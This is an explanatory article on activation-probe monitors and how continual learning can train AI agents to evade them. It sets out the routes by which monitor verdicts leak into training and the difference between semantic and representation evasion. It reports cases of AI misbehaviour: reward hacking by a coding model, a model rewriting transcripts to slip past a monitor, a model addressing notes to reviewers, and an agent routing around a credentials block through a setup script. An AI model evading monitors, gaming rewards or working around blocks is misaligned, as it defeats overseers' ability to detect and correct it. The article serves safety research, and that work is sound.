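# How continual learning can train AI agents to evade their activation monitors

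## What is an activation monitor, and what changes when the model keeps learning?

An activation monitor is a small program that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while producing an answer, and estimates from them how likely it is that something unwanted is going on, such as deception, cheating on a task or help with a cyberattack. If the estimate is high enough, the monitor raises a flag, and a person or another program decides what to do. Google and Anthropic have built such monitors for their commercial models. Developers train each monitor for one particular model, but a model that keeps learning after release gradually becomes a different model.

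### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, each list has 3,584 numbers. Together, the activations encode the information the model has computed about the text so far, but people can't read it directly.

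A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score for one property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in h by the matching weight and add up the results. If an activation had only two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5), and the probe had w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, which gives about 0.82 here.

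To find w and b, a developer collects texts with known labels (honest and deceptive answers, for instance), runs them through the model, saves the activations and fits the probe so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. This does not change the model. Wu and Wei (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that each new model needs a new probe and new labels, because a probe depends on how one particular model encodes a property.

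The monitor also has to combine the scores from a conversation's many tokens into one, and the method it uses can greatly affect how many attacks it misses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) hid requests for cyberattacks inside very long prompts full of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because the code diluted the signal. A more elaborate probe, which took the highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row, missed 3%.

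### From a score to a flag

A monitor needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. Suppose a probe scores ten answers. The four deceptive ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six honest ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags three of the four deceptive answers, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the six honest answers, so its false-positive rate is about 17%. A threshold of 0.75 would remove the false positive, but recall would drop to 50%.

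AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one. The ten answers make 24 pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The deceptive answer scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be weak. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to spot conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The best design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. In 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of them high-stakes, a probe with those rates would find 430 high-stakes cases, miss 570 and raise 990 false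 alarms. This is why developers mostly use probes as a first filter and pass the flagged cases to a slower check that uses more compute.

Developers also raise thresholds to avoid false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues chose theirs, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is sensible for a product with a huge number of harmless users, but it leaves a wide range of scores below the threshold, and bad behaviour that scores anywhere in that range is not flagged.

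### Why developers use probes

The main reason to use a probe is that it adds little computation, since the model already computes its activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion. The probe can also score each token as it appears, so a developer can stop an answer partway through.

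Probes are reasonably accurate despite their low cost. In the Gemini work, the chosen probe was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in the public version of Gemini. Anthropic ran a similar two-stage system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a trial that did not affect users. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and that the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

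Those systems look for dangerous requests from users. Probes are also useful for monitoring an agent that might itself deceive people, because its activations can reveal something its text does not. In 2024 Anthropic tested this on models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a probe from two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. On the last token of a coding prompt, before the model had written any code, this probe separated the 2023 prompts from the 2024 prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%.

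The result is less reassuring than it looks because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same test. This suggests that the difference in activations was unusually large and easy to find, and the training that planted the bad behaviour may well have caused that. Anthropic left open whether deception that arises by itself would be as easy to detect.

### Reinforcement learning and its side effects

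Much of what follows depends on reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores instead of example answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Over many rounds, whatever earns reward becomes more common, whether or not the designers intended it.

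Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe two cases that arose when Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its coding model Composer on real use. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Those examples could never bring a penalty, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In a subtler case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The team noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

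Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who want their work done will complain. This seems right for visible faults, but users don't see probe scores, so we can't expect them to report a falling one.

Developers often add a KL penalty to limit how far training can go. The algorithm then maximises

average reward − β × KL

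where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the model's own answers, of log(new probability / reference probability). The reference is usually the model as it was before this training. An answer whose probability rises from 1% to 4% contributes log 4, or about 1.39, each time it comes up, and β sets the price. The penalty looks only at output probabilities. A change in the activations that leaves those probabilities alone costs nothing.

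### Forms of continual learning

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the opening essay of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This definition covers quite different kinds of updates.

The mildest form of continual learning is text memory. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it keeps notes in a file and reads them at the start of the next session, as coding agents already do. Several copies of an agent can also share one memory bank, so that each copy can use what the others have learned.

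An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. The developer can remove the adapter later.

Regular retraining changes the model itself. Cursor collects billions of tokens from Composer's work with users, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

The most radical form of continual learning changes a model's weights while it is reading. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Knoche, 2026) describes Titans, a Google design with a memory module that adjusts its own weights whenever the input is surprising. The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Knoche knew of no leading model with live weight updates in early 2026.

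The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) limits continual learning to changes in the weights and excludes text memory, on the grounds that anyone can delete a harmful document but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. For monitoring, a definition that includes text memory is more useful, because a note in a file can carry a lesson about the monitor from one session to the next. With fixed weights, such notes can change only the agent's behaviour. The same full input always produces the same activations, so the probe is still being used on the model it was trained on. Changing the weights can also change the activations for a given text.

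*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a later essay in the LessWrong series, makes two further distinctions between updates. Updates are bounded if they can move the agent only a limited distance from the version the developer tested, and unbounded if they can move it arbitrarily far. They are legible if a person can read what the agent has learned, as with notes in plain English, and opaque if not. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and unbounded, opaque updates are by far the most dangerous, according to the essay.

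Even when an update changes a model's weights only within tight limits, its effects can be hard to see. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for updating models whose weights the developer has rounded to save space. The method stores new knowledge only in the gaps that the rounding leaves, so rounding the weights again gives back the released file exactly. The update is a separate file, which an operator can remove by subtraction. On several published models, the method stored 83–99% of a set of real facts. Liu and colleagues do not claim that test results from the original release still hold for the updated model, which computes a different function.

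### What is lost when the weights no longer stay frozen

Most current safeguards rely on the developer training the model, freezing it, testing it and then releasing it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling an ordinary chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. People therefore use the same system that the testers examined, at least until the next version. Chan also observes in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model.

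The Oxford piece uses a thought experiment to show how this could fail for a coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users object when the assistant refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. If it learns from user satisfaction, it will refuse less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. Something similar happened in a real product when a small quirk in the reward made Composer drift towards asking clarifying questions. A model can also forget to refuse harmful requests. Training on new material tends to overwrite old abilities, and the learned refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, so they can be overwritten too.

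The LessWrong series describes the loss more generally as the end of the last-mover advantage. Until now, safety measures have come after the training that gives a model its abilities, so no later learning could undo them. If learning continues after release, pre-release tests can't easily reproduce the months of memories an agent builds up on the job. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data also helps less, because the agent may encounter it later in its work.

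Monitors keep running after release, but they may not escape this problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking a model's internal safety mechanisms after every batch of updates, which could detect their decay before it shows in the model's behaviour. It acknowledges that current methods for reading a model's internals rely on the model staying fixed. Whether probes still work after ordinary updates is a separate question. The Initiative also warns that a model under continuous testing may learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safe.

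According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an agent that sees how a monitor scores its outputs, and learns from those scores, is in effect training to get past the monitor. The essay leaves open how hard it will be to keep the monitor's scores from influencing what the agent learns. A leak is any route by which they do. The feared result is evasion, in which the bad behaviour persists while the monitor's score falls. In semantic evasion, the agent writes different text, which would score low even if the monitor read the original model's activations on it. In representation evasion, the text can stay the same while the activations behind it change.

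A monitor is useful only if someone acts on its flags, for example by blocking an answer, lowering a reward or making a correction that ends up in the agent's notes. These actions change what the agent experiences, and a continual learner learns from its experience.

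## How can a monitor's verdict get into what the agent learns from?

A monitor's verdict can influence what an agent learns even if nobody sends it to the training program. The verdict leaks if reversing it for one episode (one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the last action) would change what the agent learns from. This can happen by at least seven routes, which the table lists from most to least direct.

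| Route | What the learner receives | How often | Meant as training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | A lower reward for a flagged episode | Every scored episode | Yes |
| Blocked action | A failed or delayed task | Every block | Usually not |
| Screening | Training data without the flagged episodes | Every batch of data | As data cleaning |
| Repeated sampling | Only the answers that passed | Every flagged answer | No |
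| Human reaction | Approval, rejection or a complaint | Whenever a person acts on a flag | The feedback may be, the flag is not |
| Saved message | A line in the agent's notes | Once can be enough | No |
| Developer's choice | A different checkpoint, data mix or setting | A few times per release | Only indirectly |

### Penalties and blocked actions

A developer who wants the monitor to shape behaviour can put it in the reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a finished task and loses an amount c whenever the monitor flags the episode. A plan that always finishes the task, and that the monitor flags with probability q, then earns on average

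1 − c × q

The agent can escape the penalty by giving up the plan or by carrying it out in a way that lowers q. The developer wants the first, but the formula rewards both. In this case, the developer at least knows that the monitor is part of the training and can watch for side effects.

A block can have the same effect even when the reward includes no penalty. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one, and the monitor can only stop actions. One kind of plan always works unless the monitor blocks it, which happens 90% of the time and leaves the task unfinished. This plan earns 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average, while an equally good plan that the monitor never flags earns 1. Blocking therefore acts as a penalty of 0.9, which is what the formula above gives for c = 1 and q = 0.9. If the agent initially uses both plans equally often, its average reward is 0.55.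 The blocked plan earns 0.45 less than this average and the unflagged plan 0.45 more, so reinforcement learning makes the blocked plan rarer and the unflagged plan more common.

This is good if the unflagged plan is honest, but it may not be. Say the blocked plan is to cheat by editing the tests that check the agent's code. Honest work succeeds 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average, while open cheating earns 0.1. If the monitor blocks a disguised version of the cheat only 20% of the time, that version earns 0.8, and training on these rewards favours it over honest work. Experiments are needed to show whether a real model would come across such a disguise.

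The size of the hidden penalty depends on what happens after the block. If the agent can try another approach and still finish the task 80% of the time, the openly cheating plan earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and the penalty shrinks to 0.18. A monitor that ends the task therefore creates far more pressure than one that stops a single command.

At least one company has accounted for the effect that blocks can have on training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built after its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape from a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Tests don't change the model's weights, so these blocks don't affect training. For its reinforcement learning environments, Anthropic built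 a similar classifier but modified it so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. A developer can't separate testing from training as cleanly for an agent that learns on the job, because a block that protects a customer's system also disrupts an episode that the agent may learn from.

### Dropped episodes and repeated answers

Screening, or dropping flagged episodes from the training data, still lets the monitor's verdicts affect what the agent learns from, although it looks safer than penalising those episodes. Suppose a developer wants a model to imitate 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain cheating, and a monitor flags 80 of those 100 and nothing else. Dropping the flagged transcripts leaves 920, of which 20 contain cheating. The share of cheating has improved from 10% to about 2%, but all 20 show kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

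Screening works differently in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from failures as well as successes. A dropped episode causes no update. On a task where the model mostly fails, training makes the failed attempts less likely and other behaviour more likely, including, in some cases, behaviour that gets an episode dropped. Jackson and colleagues reported that Composer developed its habit of issuing invalid commands when episodes were dropped in this way. By the same logic, an agent could learn to set off a monitor deliberately on tasks it expects to fail. On tasks where it usually succeeds, training makes successful unflagged attempts more likely and flagged behaviour less likely.

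Anthropic disclosed a case of screening in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models at the time. The model learned to imitate examples that included transcripts of earlier models, and the filters for those transcripts had access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The earlier models had learned from still earlier ones in the same way, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The effects of a leak can outlast the model in which it happened, because later models learn from that model's text.

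A system can also respond to a flag by discarding the answer and asking the model for another, until one passes. If the agent later learns from the answers it delivered, it learns from a sample that the monitor has selected. Suppose that 85% of an agent's answers are honest, 10% cheat openly and 5% cheat in a disguised way. The monitor flags 90% of the open cheating, 10% of the disguised cheating and none of the honest answers. Among the answers that pass, 1.1% cheat openly and 5.0% cheat in disguise. If the agent learns to reproduce this mix exactly, and the whole process then repeats once, open cheating falls to 0.1% and disguised cheating to 4.5%. The monitor now flags about 0.6% of first attempts, down from 9.5%, which is a drop by a factor of 17. Total cheating has fallen only from 15% to 4.7%, a factor of about three. A developer who watched only the flags would greatly overestimate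 the improvement.

The logs of such a system are also a risk, because they contain both rejected and accepted answers to the same prompt. Developers often train models on such pairs, with one answer marked as better. Someone could use the logs this way months later without knowing that a monitor had sorted the answers.

### People who react to flags

Cursor's products show how quickly human reactions can turn into training. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p,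 a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This threshold follows from the rewards, so nobody has to program it in.

Cursor chose to retrain its Tab model to stop producing bad suggestions, rather than filter them out afterwards. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Jain describes how GitHub Copilot, a rival product, apparently used a filter in 2022, with a small separate model that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%.

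A monitor's verdict could affect the reward by changing users' choices, even if the reward were calculated only from those choices. For example, the editor could display a warning next to any suggestion that a monitor had flagged, although Cursor doesn't describe doing this. If the warning cut the chance of acceptance from 40% to 20%, the average reward would fall from 0.15 to −0.05. Training would then teach the model to withhold the suggestion or to write a version that didn't trigger the warning.

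Such a loop can run several times a day. Cursor's formula for updating Tab is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so the company has to release each new version to users before it can update the model again. Jain says that releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If a new way of avoiding a warning worked, it could earn rewards the same day. For Composer, the signals include whether the agent's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that training on this feedback raised the rate at which edits stayed by 2.28% and lowered the rate of dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. They also caution that a model can learn to exploit any weak point between collecting the data and calculating the reward. A monitor that changes what users see would add another weak point.

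When professional reviewers check a monitor's flags, the monitor affects training less consistently, because only the flags they uphold have consequences. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An agent can also try to persuade reviewers. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The habit had spread from environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The model had also been adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The account of this episode doesn't connect these habits to a monitor's flags, but it shows a model learning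 to address whoever might be judging its work.

### Messages that end up in memory

An agent that keeps notes can learn about a monitor without any reward or change to its weights. Suppose a company's agent tries to open a file of passwords, and the system returns the message "Blocked: this command reads stored credentials." The agent then finds that a setup script prints the same passwords, and it finishes its task. It saves a note: "Don't open the credentials file. Run the setup script instead." The next day it reads the note and goes straight to the script. Its weights and the monitor are the same as before, but the agent now gets the passwords in a way that the monitor doesn't flag. It need not be trying to deceive anyone, since good workers also write down what went wrong and what worked.

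An agent can write a note after a single blocked command, whereas reinforcement learning usually needs many episodes to establish a habit. If copies of the agent share their notes, the lesson spreads to all of them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives an early example of such sharing, in which several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work from the same file of instructions. If the developer later trains the model on its notes or on sessions in which it used them, the lesson moves into the weights.

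How much an agent can learn from a note depends on how much the system reveals about the monitor. Anthropic tested this indirectly while checking the monitor it uses during training, which reads transcripts rather than activations. The researchers took transcripts of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make detection less likely. With a single attempt, the model lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but no hack fell below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds, with five rewrites in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. All of this happened through text, with no change to the model's weights.

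The ten-round version gave the model more attempts as well as more information, so the test can't show how much the monitor's explanations helped. The researchers had also explicitly asked the model to evade the monitor. Anthropic doesn't train its models against the monitor's verdicts, so it regards this version as unrealistically hard on the monitor. That view is reasonable for a model that has fixed weights and forgets each session, but an agent that spends weeks collecting explanations of why the system blocked it is in a situation much closer to the ten-round test.

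### Choices that developers make

Even if the agent never receives a reward, message or filtered dataset that depends on the monitor, its developers still read the monitor's reports and may use them to decide which checkpoint to release, which data to add or how long to train. Such choices carry little information. Picking one of eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits (2³ = 8), while a yes-or-no flag on each of 100,000 episodes can convey up to 100,000 bits.

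A developer can still select the wrong model using only a few bits of information from the monitor. Suppose checkpoint A cheats on 10% of its tasks and the monitor catches half of those cases, so it flags 5% of tasks. Checkpoint B cheats on only 6%, but the monitor catches 90% of those cases, so it flags 5.4% of tasks. A developer who picks the checkpoint with fewer flags will pick A, which cheats more and is harder to monitor.

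Anthropic does not train directly against its monitors or its alignment audits, but it acknowledges that it sometimes acts on what they find. For instance, after Mythos Preview behaved troublingly in early internal use, Anthropic added training environments that penalise the model for taking access rights it shouldn't have and for using destructive workarounds. It thinks there is little risk of training the model merely to look good on its tests, partly because it did not repeatedly check these environments against the tests while building them.

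Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) takes a more cautious view of such selection. It argues that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe might push a model towards forms they miss. The strength of this effect must depend on how often developers make such choices, and continual learning makes them more frequent. Composer's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 release decisions a year. If the tests before each release included a monitor's flag rate, this least direct route would regularly carry information from the monitor into training.

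### Accidental leaks

The best-documented accidental leaks, also from Anthropic, were of written reasoning. Developers try to keep a model's reasoning away from the reward because, as OpenAI reported in March 2025, strong supervision of the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given its reward code access to the reasoning of Mythos Preview in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning reached a preference model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

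The problem was wider than that. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes estimates for several models from Anthropic's August 2026 report. The share of training episodes with exposed reasoning ranged from 0.2% for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and was 2.7% for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, possibly because it counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. More than once, Anthropic believed it had removed nearly all the sources of exposure, then found others. It traced the leaks to several faulty settings in its training software, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild the system.

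A fairly simple audit could have caught the largest leak. Redwood Research suggests having a person read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 examples exposes it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. Redwood Research also describes an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in an episode and tests whether the reward changes.

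The effect of these leaks on the models is harder to determine. In April, Anthropic was unsure whether the exposure had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, it believed that the leak had made the model's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, based on a test in which a model pursues a secret side task. A Redwood researcher suspects that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. In the researcher's view, Claude models don't separate reasoning sharply from answers, so ordinary training on the answers also shapes the reasoning. If that is right, a monitor that reads the reasoning can lose its value even without a leak.

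None of these disclosures involves an activation probe, and there seems to be no public case of a probe's verdicts leaking into a commercial model's training. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that it did not train against monitors that read activations, and both exceptions it listed concerned written reasoning. This is only mildly reassuring, because the error in the reward code went unnoticed through several models. A probe's influence could be harder to find, because if a probe blocks an action and the task fails, the reward code receives an ordinary failure, and someone who reads 100 examples of the code's input may see nothing wrong.

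## Can a model learn to evade a probe if no gradient passes through the probe?

A model can learn to evade a probe even if no gradient passes through the probe, mostly by writing different text. Training can also change the model's activations on a given text, but much less directly than when a gradient does pass through the probe.

A gradient lists, for each of a model's weights, the rate at which some quantity, such as the average reward, rises as that weight increases. Training computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves the quantity. A probe's score depends on the activations, which depend on the weights, so a training program can compute a gradient for the score as well. The score is attached if the program uses that gradient to update the model, and detached if the program treats the score as a fixed number when computing the update.

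### Two ways to lower the average score

Suppose a developer wants to lower the probe's average score over all the answers a model might give to a prompt x. This average is the expected probe cost:

C(θ) = Σ π_θ(y | x) × s_θ(x, y)

Here θ is the model's weights and y is one possible answer. The model gives this answer with probability π_θ(y | x), and s_θ(x, y) is the probe's score when the model processes the answer. Σ sums over all possible answers.

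The weights appear twice in this formula, so changing them can lower the average penalty in two ways. Suppose a model cheats 40% of the time, with a probe score of 0.9, and answers honestly 60% of the time, with a score of 0.1. The average penalty is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. If the model cheats only 30% of the time, the penalty falls to 0.34. It also falls to 0.34 if the model still cheats 40% of the time but the same cheating text scores 0.7.

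The gradient has one term for each of these changes:

∇C = E[s_θ(x, y) × ∇log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇s_θ(x, y)]

Here ∇ means "the gradient of", and E means the average over answers sampled from the model. The formula follows from the product rule, which gives one sum containing ∇π and another containing ∇s. Because ∇π equals π × ∇log π, both sums are averages over sampled answers. The first term changes which answers the model gives, and the second changes the score of a fixed answer. Detaching the score removes the second term.

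*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives this split for a loss that sums a probe's scores over tokens. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) had already given a general version, and *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) states it for any loss in which the weights affect both the random choice and the loss assigned to each outcome.

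The second term is powerful because its gradient gives the direction that lowers the probe's score fastest. For a linear probe with score w · h + b, that means moving the activation h in the direction opposite to w. In the two-number example from earlier, h = (1.5, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −1, which gives a score of 1.5. Moving h by −0.2 × w gives (1.1, 0.7), which scores 0.5. Training then pushes the weights toward producing such a shift, whether or not the answer changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses an attached score in this way. Its loss includes a penalty of max(0, 1 + score) for each token, so the pressure on a token's activation stops only when its score reaches −1. Models quickly evaded probes that stayed frozen during this training.

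### Four answers to one task

With a detached score, the training program gets only a number from the probe for each answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives the full formula, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

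Suppose a model writes four answers to a coding task. Passing the tests earns 1, and the penalty equals the probe's score.

| Answer | Task reward | Probe score | Net reward | Advantage | Advantage without the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.475 | +0.25 |
| Open cheat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.325 | +0.25 |
| Cheat that reads as clean | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.375 | +0.25 |
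| Failure | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.525 | −0.75 |

The average net reward is 0.425. With the probe, training now discourages the open cheat. But it reinforces the clean-reading cheat almost as strongly as the honest pass. It also reinforces that cheat more strongly than it would have without the probe, because the penalty on the open cheat lowers the average that all four answers are measured against. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, doesn't change this comparison.

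The honest pass still has the highest reward, so it might eventually become the most common answer, though that may take many rounds of training. Suppose each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(net reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After three rounds, the ratio of clean-reading cheats to open cheats has grown about eightfold, while the ratio of honest passes to clean-reading cheats has grown by only 35%. If the model starts with five clean-reading cheats for every honest pass, it takes about 16 rounds for honest passes to become as common as clean-reading cheats.

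When the model can't solve a task honestly, the best answer training can reinforce is a cheat with a clean probe reading. Replacing the honest pass with a second failure lowers the average net reward to 0.175. That cheat then has an advantage of +0.625, and the other three answers have negative advantages. Whether a detached penalty produces honesty or disguise therefore depends partly on how often the model can earn the reward honestly.

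### Does detaching the score only slow evasion down?

A LessWrong post, *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, argues that moving a probe from the loss into the reward just replaces one optimiser with a slower one. Reinforcement learning is meant for problems where no useful gradient is available, and it can still teach a model to lie in ways the probe doesn't detect. The post argues that even if an extremely good probe missed a lie in only one of every 10,000 sampled answers, large training runs would still find and reinforce such lies.

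The sampling part of this argument is convincing. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model for 400 steps with 256 answers per step, or 102,400 answers in total. Even in a run this modest, a lie that the model tells once in 10,000 answers should appear about ten times. How fast the lie then spread would depend on its reward compared with the alternatives.

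But a reply to the post points out that, even with sampling, only an attached score directly favours changing a model's activations while keeping its answers the same. A developer could rotate all of the activations and adjust the weights that read and write them so that every answer kept the same probability. In the two-number example, a quarter turn changes h from (1.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5), and the probe's score falls from 1.5 to −3.5, so an attached score favours the rotation. With a detached score, reinforcement learning rewards the model for giving answers that score low. It doesn't directly favour the rotation, because a rotation that leaves every log π_θ(y | x) unchanged contributes nothing to the first term of the gradient.

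So the post is right that detaching won't stop evasion, and the reply is right that detaching changes which kind to expect. It is less clear which kind is worse. Wong and colleagues worry more about changed activations, since these could break other tools for reading the model while its answers look normal. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, guesses the opposite, that evasion learned through rewards would generalise to more probes, while a gradient through one probe would mostly break that probe. The guess is plausible for disguised text, because many monitors may miss the same disguises.

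### Telling the two kinds of evasion apart

The first term of the gradient can cause semantic evasion on its own, in which the model replaces bad answers that score high with bad answers that score low. The second term directly causes representation evasion, in which the same bad answer comes to score lower, but representation evasion can also happen without the second term.

A developer who has kept a copy of the original model can measure each kind by running the same text through both models. The test needs three averages, all from the same frozen probe and all over answers known to be bad:

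- A is the score when the original model reads its own bad answers.
- B is the score when the original model reads the trained model's bad answers.
- C is the score when the trained model reads those same answers.

The drop from A to B measures semantic evasion, because only the text changes. Between B and C, only the model reading the text changes, so that drop measures the change in representation. Both models must read the same prompt and answer, token for token, without generating anything new. If A is 0.9, B is 0.4 and C is 0.25, the text accounts for 0.5 of the total drop of 0.65, and the activations account for 0.15.

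In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) ran a version of this test on the open model Llama 2 7B after undoing its safety training. They rewarded it for harmful answers that a probe failed to flag, with no gradient through the probe. The changed text accounted for about 70% of the drop in the probe's recall, and the changed activations for the rest. This suggests that detached scores mostly produce semantic evasion, but representation evasion isn't negligible. The model could earn the reward only by evading the probe, so the pressure to evade was stronger than in ordinary training.

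The test requires someone to know which answers are bad, because a model that has become honest will also, correctly, score lower. The split can also depend on the order of the comparison, so running the original model's answers through the trained model, instead of the other way round, may give different shares. And a drop from B to C doesn't show that the penalty caused it, because almost any training moves activations. To find out how much the penalty contributed, a developer needs a second model given the same training without the penalty.

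### Why the activations still move

Detaching a probe's score stops gradients from passing through the probe, but training still updates the model whose activations the probe reads. As Fel and colleagues write, "detachment does not freeze the reader". Making one answer more likely changes weights throughout the network, including those in the layers below the probe. The same weights compute the activations for other answers, so those activations can change too.

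Suppose the clean-reading cheat describes its edit to the tests as routine maintenance. Reinforcing this answer may strengthen whatever internal process treats such edits as routine, and that process may also become active when the model cheats openly. The probe's score for the open cheat might then fall from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the text hasn't changed. In the next group of four answers, the open cheat's net reward would be 0.5 and its advantage only −0.025, so training would almost stop discouraging it. If the score fell further, training would begin to reinforce it.

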